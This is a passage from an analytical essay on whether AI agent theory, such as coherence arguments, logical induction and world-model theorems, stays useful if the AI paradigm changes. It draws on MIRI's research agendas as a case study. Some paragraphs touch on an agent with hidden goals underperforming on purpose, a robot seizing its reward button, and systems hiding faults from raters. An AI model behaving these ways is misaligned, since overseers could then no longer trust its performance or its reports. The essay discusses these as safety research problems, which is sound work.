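- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and D.
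- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

An agent whose preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity chooses among gambles with finitely many outcomes as if it were maximising expected utility. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the first three axioms with money pumps that Gustafsson considers compelling, but for Continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

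This argument doesn't depend on how the agent works, but it does assume that the agent judges each trade on its own. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* discusses the common reply that an agent might foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade. An agent that reasons backwards from the last trade knows that if it holds B, it will pay $1 to get A. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A and $99, which it likes less than C and $100. So it accepts C, refuses B, and loses nothing. Dougherty's modified pump is meant to exploit such an agent too, by appealing to dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option that is worse whatever happens.

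Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It would end up with A, but with two cents less than if it had taken A at the start. It can avoid this by planning ahead, or by remembering that it could have had A for free and refusing any trade that leaves it with A and less money. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that writers on AI risk have overlooked such possibilities. According to the essay, no theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing strategies that are worse than others available to it.

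This objection seems right about the theorems, but it doesn't refute Gustafsson. It is a philosophical question whether a rational agent may let options it turned down earlier affect its choices now, and his case for Completeness can be persuasive without being a theorem. For premise 3, this means that the theorems hold but constrain agents less than people often assume.

### How coherent language models are

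Early evidence suggested that LLMs were moving towards the condition. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that preferences sampled independently from LLMs were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models.

Results from the summer of 2026 are more mixed. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models a choice between investments with different returns and risks. The models' choices were almost always transitive. But how much a model valued an option could change when the option moved to a different position in the menu, or when a plainly worse third option was added. The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable, but their strength varied, which affects a choice only when two options are nearly equal. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

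Other experiments found larger failures. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on estimating what a described person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. If the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost $250, the price of the second should be able to rise by $100 before the person is indifferent between them. When asked directly about such price differences, the models persistently gave answers that disagreed with their answers about single items, so no single utility function could produce both. However, this tests how well models judge somebody else's preferences, and a model could fail it even if its own preferences were consistent.

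*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether random noise could explain such inconsistencies. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

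They suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use one or another each time. Three equally common rankings are enough to produce a cycle:

- A, B, C;
- B, C, A;
- C, A, B.

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which a group of consistent voters produces an inconsistent majority. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the estimate was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, which have one right answer, so some of the rankings found on the car dilemmas probably reflect muddled knowledge rather than competing values.

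All seven models were small by current standards, and the trend Mazeika and colleagues found gives some reason to expect larger models to do better. Current models seem to roughly meet the condition when a choice is clear but not when it is close. If Chawla and colleagues are right, voting theory may describe some models better than single-agent theory does. Voting theory also applies to any architecture, but safety researchers who had studied only single agents would have studied the wrong theory for those models.

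### Beliefs that nobody can profit from

Standard probability theory has trouble with facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, then that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the logician's sense that any true statement implies every other. Under the laws of probability, a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. So an ideal reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit before calculating it.

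*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that need time to think. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% must be willing to buy or sell shares in that statement at 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

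Suppose a reasoner always gives a 30% chance to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7". About a tenth of the digits are sevens, so a trader that sold a share for 30 cents on each new digit and paid out $1 for each seven would make an average of 20 cents a share, or about $200 after 1,000 digits. The trader could limit its risk by waiting for the reasoner to compute old digits before betting on new ones. Its profit would grow without limit, so the reasoner isn't a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price would have to approach 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

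Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same standard. A logical inductor recognizes patterns among mathematical statements before it can prove them, learns what its own beliefs are without running into paradoxes, and gives more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones. They also show that a computer program can meet the standard. For any trader, the program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain from trading, so each day it combines a larger set of traders into one and sets prices for that combined trader.

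The result covers every reasoner that meets the standard, whatever its design, but the standard concerns only the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could hold absurd beliefs for its first million days. No finite record of a system's behaviour can therefore show whether it meets the standard, and every real AI has a finite record. The paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and notes that it wastes computing power and doesn't make decisions.

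### What competent agents must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that an agent is competent, which is much closer to something that companies are trying to build. It proves that such an agent's choices encode a predictive model of its environment, "regardless of the details of its training and architecture".

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the state exactly and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, sometimes with a choice between two sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent's failure rate is at most *δ* if its chance of achieving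 each goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

The proof uses the agent's choices to measure the probabilities. Suppose an action leads to *s′* 30% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that involves trying the action 100 times, and it must commit at the start to getting *s′* either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent will bet on "more than" when *k* is 10 and on "at most" when *k* is 50. The experimenter varies *k* and finds that the agent switches at about 30, which indicates a probability of about 30%. If the agent's failure rate is at most 10%, it can pick the worse bet only when that bet has at least about a 47% chance of winning, so it must switch close to 30.

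This gives an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an event with a 50% chance, an agent that handles 101 subgoals with a 10% failure rate has an error of at most √(0.5 / (100 × 0.9)), or about 7.5 percentage points. The next table gives the bound in percentage points for other cases.

| Subgoals in sequence | 50% event, 10% failure rate | 50% event, 90% failure rate | 1% event, 10% failure rate |
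|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | No limit | 15 |
| 11 | 24 | 71 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 0.5 |

Even an agent that usually fails must know a good deal about its environment if it can sometimes manage very long tasks. But the last column is discouraging for safety, because people would want a model to include rare disasters. With 101 subgoals, the possible error for a 1% event is larger than 1%, so a competent agent may treat the event as impossible. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.1 percentage points, the agent would have to handle about 22,000 subgoals.

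Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it only cares about the result of its next action. Even if such an agent performs its task perfectly, we can't learn anything about the probabilities from its choices.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the condition, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. This is encouraging because real agents will violate the condition too.

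Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. The guarantee is somewhat weaker: with 201 subgoals and a 10% failure rate, the error bound for a 50% event is about 8 percentage points for an agent that may randomise, compared with 5 in the original theorem. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) assumes only that the agent is competent on average over a set of tasks, and concludes that it encodes a model of part of its environment.

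*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also assumes only that an agent is competent on average. Its error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as tasks get longer, so an agent that falls short by 5% on average could be at least 5 points off however long the tasks are. Nayebi shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs something like a memory of what it believes, and that tasks with separate blocks or changing conditions require further kinds of internal structure. But the tasks force an agent to know only what they test, so an agent that has never needed to predict how people react to being deceived need not have any model of that.

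Real environments don't fit the theorem's assumptions neatly. Nobody can list the states of an office or a laboratory, or say how well the best possible agent would do there. But AI companies are selling competence over long tasks, and models already complete software tasks that would take a person hours. A system that can't manage long tasks is also less likely to take over the world, so the theorem tends to apply to the most dangerous systems.

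### Ideal agents and the ones people build

In 2017 the researcher who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, published a careful case against relying on this kind of theory. He was assessing "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent theory that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was pursuing. This research aimed at a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide, and logical induction was one of its results.

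He found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to design or fix a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every environment a computer could simulate. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, which he considered a much weaker kind of usefulness. No computer can run AIXI, and he worried that any workable approximation would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Describing a neural network as an approximation to an ideal reasoner might not help anyone predict how the network would fail.

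He put the chance that such theory would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%, and the chance that a mature version would help people build it safely at about 20%. He lowered the second figure to about 10% after considering other research that might serve the same purpose, particularly training AI to reason in ways that people approve of. He still wanted to fund some of the theory, partly because few others would.

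MIRI replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field was already using. It saw better precedents in the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which gave engineers the right tools and a way to tell whether they were making progress. MIRI also pointed out that any AI reasoning about the physical world will be unsure what its own knowledge implies, so a theory of that uncertainty should be useful whatever the AI's design.

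The precedents are good, but an engineer can measure how noisy a telephone line is and use Shannon's theory to calculate how much information it can carry, whereas nobody can measure whether a system is a logical inductor. The world-model theorems are a better answer to the objection, because their conditions can be at least roughly measured in small environments and the experiments suggest that the conclusion still holds when a system doesn't meet them.

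The assessment also gives some support to premise 3. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI won't look like today's. If that chance is 30%, and the theory would apply to 60% of such systems but only 10% of those resembling today's, the total is 25%. On the moderate estimate, 43% of late worlds and 19% of early ones need a new paradigm, so the theory would apply in about 32% of late worlds and 20% of early ones. The 60% and 10% are invented, but as long as the first number is higher than the second, the theory is more likely to apply in late worlds than in early ones.

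### AI that isn't much like an agent

Transformative AI may not consist of systems that pursue goals. It could be a collection of narrow services, a model that predicts text but has no goals, or people whose thinking AI has greatly improved. Some safety researchers who hold this view would prefer a theory that covers all intelligent systems, not only agents.

*Orthogonality is expensive* raises a technical version of this worry. Agent theory often divides an agent into a model of the world, a set of goals, and a planner that uses the model to pursue the goals, but many learned systems have no such parts. They learn directly which action to take, because working this out once during training takes less computation than planning afresh every time. But they are less flexible, because a policy that suits one goal may do badly at another.

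Richens and colleagues' theorem covers systems of this kind if they are competent at long tasks. Their choices then encode a world model, even if they never use it for planning. It also covers a collection of services that can together achieve long sequences of goals. It doesn't cover a tool that answers each question as well as possible and ignores what happens next. If all powerful AI were like that, much of agent theory would have little to apply to.

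Late AI seems likely to be agent-like, because businesses want AI that can finish a job. Buchanan and Foster note that models already negotiate on people's behalf and advise households on their savings. Some agent theorists say their subject ought to cover markets, large organisations and LLMs, which are all agent-like to a degree. They say they mostly study ideal agents because the mathematics for more realistic ones doesn't exist yet. The objection that the theory doesn't fit real systems is therefore stronger against the current theory than against what it could become.

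### The theory's own paradigm

Agent theory has also favoured a particular architecture. In the 2000s, safety researchers pictured advanced AI as a maximiser of expected utility that stands outside its environment, receives observations and sends back actions. Many hoped to start from this ideal and add realistic details one at a time, as physicists add friction to a simple model. But a real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, other agents may be able to predict it, and its thinking takes time and energy. These difficulties, known as embedded agency, proved much harder to deal with than friction, and some critics conclude that the starting point was wrong.

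If they are right, premise 2 also applies to theory, because a paradigm change within agent theory could make older results less valuable. In the illustration at the start of the argument, theory had a transfer of 0.9. If there is also a 30% chance that the theory's own framework changes before AI arrives, and a result keeps half its value in that case, the transfer falls to 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.77.

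Theorists have made some progress on these problems with formal models in which agents reason about one another without standing outside the world, though these models still assume unrealistic amounts of computing power. Others have proposed alternatives to the maximiser, such as "shard theory", which describes a trained system as a bundle of simpler drives that different situations activate. ricraz, in *ricraz's Shortform*, complains that shard theory's supporters are so keen to refute the maximiser that they ignore the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from such bundles. Chawla and colleagues' evidence of several rankings inside one model makes that question more pressing.

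Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, wants to prove that any process that succeeds across a wide range of worlds must be something like an agent, with a model of which world it is in. Such a proof would establish what was previously assumed. The world-model theorems provide part of it, but they don't show that a competent system has stable goals of its own, because in those theorems the experimenter supplies the goals.

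### A science of deep learning

Researchers can get durable results without studying every possible agent. Those working on the science of deep learning look for regularities that hold across neural networks in general, such as how performance grows with compute, or which of the possible solutions gradient descent tends to find. Their results would still hold after changes up to level 3, where AI still consists of neural networks trained by gradient descent.

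Focusing on the science of deep learning loses little generality. The chance that a late world has moved away from deep learning was between 10% and a third. Suppose a result in this science keeps 90% of its value if AI is still deep learning and 20% if it isn't. On average, it then keeps between 67% and 83% of its value, compared with 90% for a result in agent theory that avoids a paradigm change of its own. An hour of work on the science of deep learning therefore needs to be only 8% to 35% more useful to make up for being less durable.

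Research on real neural networks could easily be more useful than agent theory, because researchers can test their ideas within days or weeks. Altair is unsure what role experiments have in agent theory and expects even small results to take years. One reader asked him how anyone would know whether the work was making real progress. This is a fair worry, because the field has few outside checks.

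There are still reasons to do some agent theory. Altair observes that far more people work on machine learning than on agent foundations, so an extra person may find easier problems in agent theory. Better understanding of deep learning can also help companies build more powerful AI sooner, and agent theory probably does this less. The science of deep learning might explain what training usually produces, while a theorem about all competent agents can rule something out whatever the training method. Nayebi's work partly connects the two subjects, since it starts from the tasks on which people evaluate an agent and derives what the agent must contain.

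In a late world at level 3, the science of deep learning looks like the better hedge for most researchers. Agent theory has a clearer advantage if AI reaches level 4 or 5, or if researchers can use it to answer a safety question that they can't answer with experiments on networks.

### True theorems and useful ones

The theorem about world models will still be true in 2045, whatever AI looks like by then. But it is useful for safety only if someone can check that a real system meets its condition, and if the conclusion helps them decide what to build or whether to trust the system.

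The money-pump argument would help little with such decisions, because an agent that wants people to flourish and one that wants to fill the planet with factories can both be fully coherent. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to have almost any attitude to risk they chose, so whoever trains a model chooses its preferences. Coherence makes an agent easier to predict once its goals are known, but for safety the goals are usually the hard part.

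Richens and colleagues offer a more practical method, which extracts a world model from an agent without access to its weights. People could use the model to check whether a plan is safe. At present, the method requires too many estimates for larger environments. The test environment had 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, probabilities to estimate, while an environment described by just 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The method also assumes that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal the experimenter gives it. An agent with hidden goals might do badly on purpose, in which case the method's guarantee would not hold.

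Altair uses proofs to understand how agents behave and doesn't expect them to deliver a guaranteed-safe AI. That aim is reasonable, and logical induction may have achieved it. But the value of work with this aim is hard to measure, before or after a change of paradigm.

This matters for premise 3 because a theorem that is useless today will still be useless even if all of its value transfers to a new paradigm. Suppose 43% of late worlds have a new paradigm, in which work on today's models keeps 40% of its value and theory keeps 90%. Averaged over all late worlds, work on today's models keeps 74% of its value and theory keeps 96%. An hour of theory is then the better choice for late worlds only if it was initially worth at least 78% as much as an hour of work on today's models. On the 2017 assessment's figures, it was probably worth less than that.

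The premise is much stronger if a new paradigm would make the theory more useful than it is now. There is some reason to expect this, because the designs that LeCun and Byrnes favour both plan with a learned world model and so resemble the agents in the theory more than an LLM does. If the chance that the theory applies rose from 10% to 60%, as in the earlier illustration, an hour of work on the theory would be worth 3.15 times as much on average in late worlds, and the threshold would fall from 78% to about 24%.

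A sixfold rise is probably too optimistic, since systems that act directly may remain cheaper than systems that plan. Researchers can already look for evidence, because some agents, such as the Dreamer family of reinforcement learners, have an explicit world model. If agent theory could predict or fix a failure in one of these agents, researchers would have much better reason to expect it to help with their successors.

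## A test case in MIRI's two research agendas

MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit behind logical induction, has several times had to choose between general theory and architecture-specific work. In 2014 it picked problems it expected to matter whenever powerful AI arrived and whatever form it took. In 2016 it moved half its researchers to problems that would matter most if AI came fairly soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. It has changed course several times since, partly because its leaders came to think there was little time left.

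### An agenda for any date

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They left out problems that already attracted plenty of researchers or that people could safely hand over to AI. Their main topics were how an agent should model a world that it is part of, make decisions, reason about facts it hasn't had time to work out, and reason reliably about agents smarter than itself.

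Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program treats the game as a tree of possible moves and works backwards from the possible endings. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal can explain why a shortcut should work. They wanted a similar description of what an intelligent agent does. They granted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, and that this could happen with AI smarter than people, but they doubted that anyone could make an AI built that way safe. They also acknowledged that early work might prove irrelevant.

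This case for theory relies on premise 3, and on the stronger claim that people can't make very capable AI safe without the theory, whatever method they use to build it. It doesn't use premise 1, because Soares and Fallenstein never predicted that a new paradigm would replace the old one.

### The split of 2016

In May 2016 MIRI announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half its team, would spend most of the next year or more on a new agenda. Deep learning had shown that fairly simple neural networks could be powerful and general, so they wanted to ask what would happen if similar methods led to AGI. Changing views about when AGI would arrive also contributed. The researcher who led the agenda later recalled thinking, around March, that people in AI safety should pay more attention to machine learning, at about the time some colleagues began to expect AGI sooner.

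MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained the division that July. The new agenda was meant to help more if advanced AI was "relatively near" and descended fairly directly from current machine learning, while the older one was more agnostic about when and how AI would develop. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, their slides for an August workshop, listed three assumptions:

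- future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning;
- AGI might arrive within 20 years, and it is useful to focus on that possibility;
- researchers can usefully study how to build AI that carries out limited tasks.

Twenty years from 2016 is 2036, the cut-off for an early world. The assumptions about date and method go together because AI is more likely to use today's methods if it comes soon, which also supports premise 1. But MIRI was hedging in the opposite direction, since it already had a general theory under way and added architecture-specific work to cover early worlds.

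In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (MIRI, 2017), a written version of the talk, the speaker wasn't confident that all three assumptions were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. People with long timelines could still support the agenda because early scenarios were more urgent, and those who expected a very different AGI could support it because its machine-learning parts were easier to study and unlikely to become completely irrelevant.

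MIRI also hoped the new agenda would make it easier to collaborate with machine-learning researchers, and its director described the split as a natural result of hiring people with their own views, not as a change of strategy. This makes the case a weaker test of the argument than the slides suggest.

### Two of the machine-learning problems

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight problems. One was inductive ambiguity identification, or getting a system to detect when its training examples leave an important question unanswered. The paper retold a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Its pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, so it had learned to measure brightness. A safer system would have detected that it had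 no examples of American tanks in sunshine and requested clarification about them.

One existing approach was "Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK, which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It answers when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. In the simplest case, the person is always right and one of the learner's *n* hypotheses is true. The learner then never answers wrongly, and it asks at most *n* − 1 questions because each one eliminates at least one false hypothesis. If the two hypotheses are "type of tank" and "brightness", asking about a single picture of an American tank in sunshine is enough to tell which is true.

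The guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is true, which is the normal situation for a system smaller than the world it is learning about. Efficient versions also exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. MIRI therefore tried a weaker requirement, that for every possible rule *f*,

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*.

*Q*(*f*) is the probability the system gives the rule before seeing any data, *P*(*f*) is the probability it ideally should have given, and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 10, a rule that should get 20% must get at least 2%. Initial results suggested that a system meeting this condition could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic mistakes, at least in some settings.

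Another of the eight was the problem of generalizable environmental goals. In reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the system through its sensors. If a person presses a button each time a robot makes a sandwich, a capable enough robot could get more reward by taking the button and pressing it itself. Taylor and colleagues suggested defining the goal in terms of the robot's own model of the world. Let *G* be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, and let *φ* be a function that compresses any state *s* into a short list of numbers. The robot then tries to maximise

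*U*(*s*) = −‖*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(*G*)‖,

where the bars stand for the distance between the two lists, so that *U* is highest when the state resembles *G*.

The difficulty is choosing *φ*. If it keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, a printed picture of a sandwich shouldn't count as a sandwich, because the robot would see the paper if it moved the camera. But if the robot connects its sensors to a perfect simulation, then whatever it does, its observations will match those from a room with a real sandwich, so *φ* may treat the two states as the same. Taylor and colleagues suggested exploring a requirement that *φ* change slowly, though they had not yet formalised it. Just before entering the simulation, the robot could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so that state is far from *G*, and a slow *φ* can't jump from there to *G* in one step.

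Both problems depend on the paradigm, but only loosely. They arise when a system learns what people want from examples or rewards, and someone who wrote an AI's goals by hand would face different ones. Neither problem requires a particular network or even gradient descent, so both should remain after a level 4 change. Environmental goals would be a serious problem for the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, since it too would learn from reward. Soares and Fallenstein had even included ambiguity identification in the 2014 agenda. The two agendas therefore differed less than their stated assumptions did, and work on the newer one would probably have stayed useful after a change of paradigm more than most safety research on today's LLMs would.

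### Why the new agenda stalled

In August 2016, MIRI expected to make modest progress on the new agenda that year, but it made little. The agenda's leader later judged that the work on ambiguity was probably a dead end, and that thinking about the other problems had clarified them only slightly. In July 2017, MIRI (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) confirmed that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda, which had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas.

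Agent foundations had meanwhile produced logical induction. In the same review, MIRI scored its public progress in three areas of that agenda from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Prediction for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Embedded world-models, including logical induction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

MIRI was assessing its own work, and the categories don't separate the two agendas cleanly. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, robust delegation, which concerns handing tasks to a trustworthy AI, also covers most of the machine-learning agenda.

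The leader thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very hard. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, whereas researchers in agent foundations chose problems that they strongly sensed had a solution. Before logical induction, for example, a mathematician could already suspect that some method of reasoning about unproved statements would work in the long run. The machine-learning problems also had no clear test of success. It wasn't obvious that the problem of environmental goals could be stated precisely in mathematics, so a theorist might not recognise a solution. The leader also came to believe that people's concepts in this area were too confused to formalise, and that researchers would need new ones before they could state the right problems.

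None of these reasons has much to do with dependence on a paradigm. Philosophical confusion affects agent foundations too, and the leader thought that every agenda, including agent foundations, either contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of AI safety. Agent foundations also had an advantage in this comparison because its problems were easier to pose. Logical induction concerns beliefs in the long run, while the machine-learning agenda tried to deal directly with how to give a powerful system the right goals. A field with better-posed problems will produce more theorems, but it won't necessarily do more to make AI safe.

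The agenda's slow progress is also weak evidence about experimental work on existing systems, because the agenda was mostly theoretical. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and the agenda's leader preferred theory to experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published the same year, would be a better comparison. It covered several of the same problems but concentrated on what researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems.

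The new agenda didn't get a full year of three people's effort either. Its leader mostly worked on other things, including logical induction, partly because the agenda's problems were discouraging. Even a full effort would have been only one attempt by a small team, at an institute that had mainly recruited mathematicians.

### An attempt to replace gradient descent

In 2017 MIRI also began a more ambitious project, which its *2018 Update* (2018) described as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". These would do the job of gradient descent but produce systems that people could understand and direct. This is a level 4 change on the ladder. MIRI was now trying to create a safer paradigm itself, as well as develop theory that would still apply under whichever paradigm came next. It didn't expect its algorithms to compete with ordinary machine learning on efficiency,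 or to classify images any time soon. It kept the technical details secret and continued its work on agent foundations.

In December 2020, MIRI's director Nate Soares wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given when AGI might arrive. The failure of a small team's secret project is weak evidence about whether anyone could replace gradient descent, but it suggests that safety researchers can't count on choosing the next paradigm themselves.

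MIRI still counted two new frameworks from agent foundations among its most interesting public work of 2020, so this does not show that the research failed. One, Cartesian frames, describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The other, infra-Bayesianism, is for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, a case that was also the main weakness of the KWIK learner. General theory may therefore help with a problem from the machine-learning agenda, although a framework is still a long way from a working system.

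### Too little time for theory

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how many years away AGI was. Their median answer was nine years, or about 2032, though one researcher said 52. The institute then put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. By May 2024, it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

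That June, *MIRI updates* announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had backed the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

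The stated reason was lack of time, and did not concern whether the theory would transfer to new kinds of AI. This fits the argument, since people who come to expect early worlds should lose interest in work that is useful mainly in late ones. MIRI's timelines have stayed short. In *The Problem* (2024, last revised December 2025), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* reports an interview in which Soares put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years above 50%. That leaves less than half of his probability for late worlds.

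The assumptions of 2016 have held up well so far. Deep learning is still the leading method, and AGI by 2036 looks more likely than it did then. The agenda's questions are also still relevant, even though Taylor and colleagues wrote before the transformer and often had reinforcement learners in mind. For example, they asked how to help a person judge the output of a system that might hide its faults, which has become a practical problem now that companies train LLMs partly on human ratings.

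Deep learning hasn't been replaced, so nobody has yet needed the 2014 agenda as a hedge. That doesn't make the agenda a mistake, since a hedge can be worth having even if it is never needed. But it leaves MIRI's history with no direct evidence of how useful the theory would be after a change of paradigm.

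## How much weight late scenarios deserve in choosing research

MIRI's leaders stopped backing agent foundations largely because they expected to run out of time. That reason is weaker for someone who gives late AI a 35% chance, as in the baseline. But the weight late scenarios deserve also depends on how much good an extra year of work does in them. If it does a tenth as much good as in an early scenario, a 35% chance of late AI deserves the same weight as a 3.5% chance would if the work did equal good in both.

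### Cotton-Barratt's model

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for two situations: S (soon), in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L (later), in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The value *v* of a little extra work on either situation is the probability *p* of facing it, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra work solves the problem.

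Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten, so extra work has diminishing returns. Suppose the problem could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each of the four tenfold ranges equally likely. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. The second step takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year in it adds a tenth as much to the chance of success. In general, if the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total resources *r*, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*r*.

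Cotton-Barratt also included nearsightedness, through a factor *n* for how relevant today's work will turn out to be. So *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*, and

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

The resources in this formula include all the relevant work anyone will do before the solution is needed, not just the work done so far. They are larger if AI arrives later, because there are more years to work and probably more people working.

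He then asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Eight gave a probability ratio after a discussion, and he received five estimates of each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 | 30 |
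| Past work, later to soon | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for early AI looked about three times as valuable as extra work for late AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that a field grows exponentially from whatever size it has. If somebody adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is near or far. An hour of work is a bigger percentage of a smaller field, so the ratio becomes

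*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S),

where *h* is the work done up to now. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for later AI comes out about one and a half times as valuable. Most of that value comes from attracting other people to the problem.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He thought they showed that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, and he took them as weak support for doing more work on early AI. That support depends on whose estimates one uses. In the first model, the lowest answers to every question give 0.12 and the highest give 153.

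### The same model with newer forecasts

Early AI no longer looks unlikely. The baseline's ratio of early to late AI is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, instead of 0.22. The next table keeps the other medians from 2015 and changes only this ratio.

| Forecast | Chance of late arrival | Direct model | Growth model |
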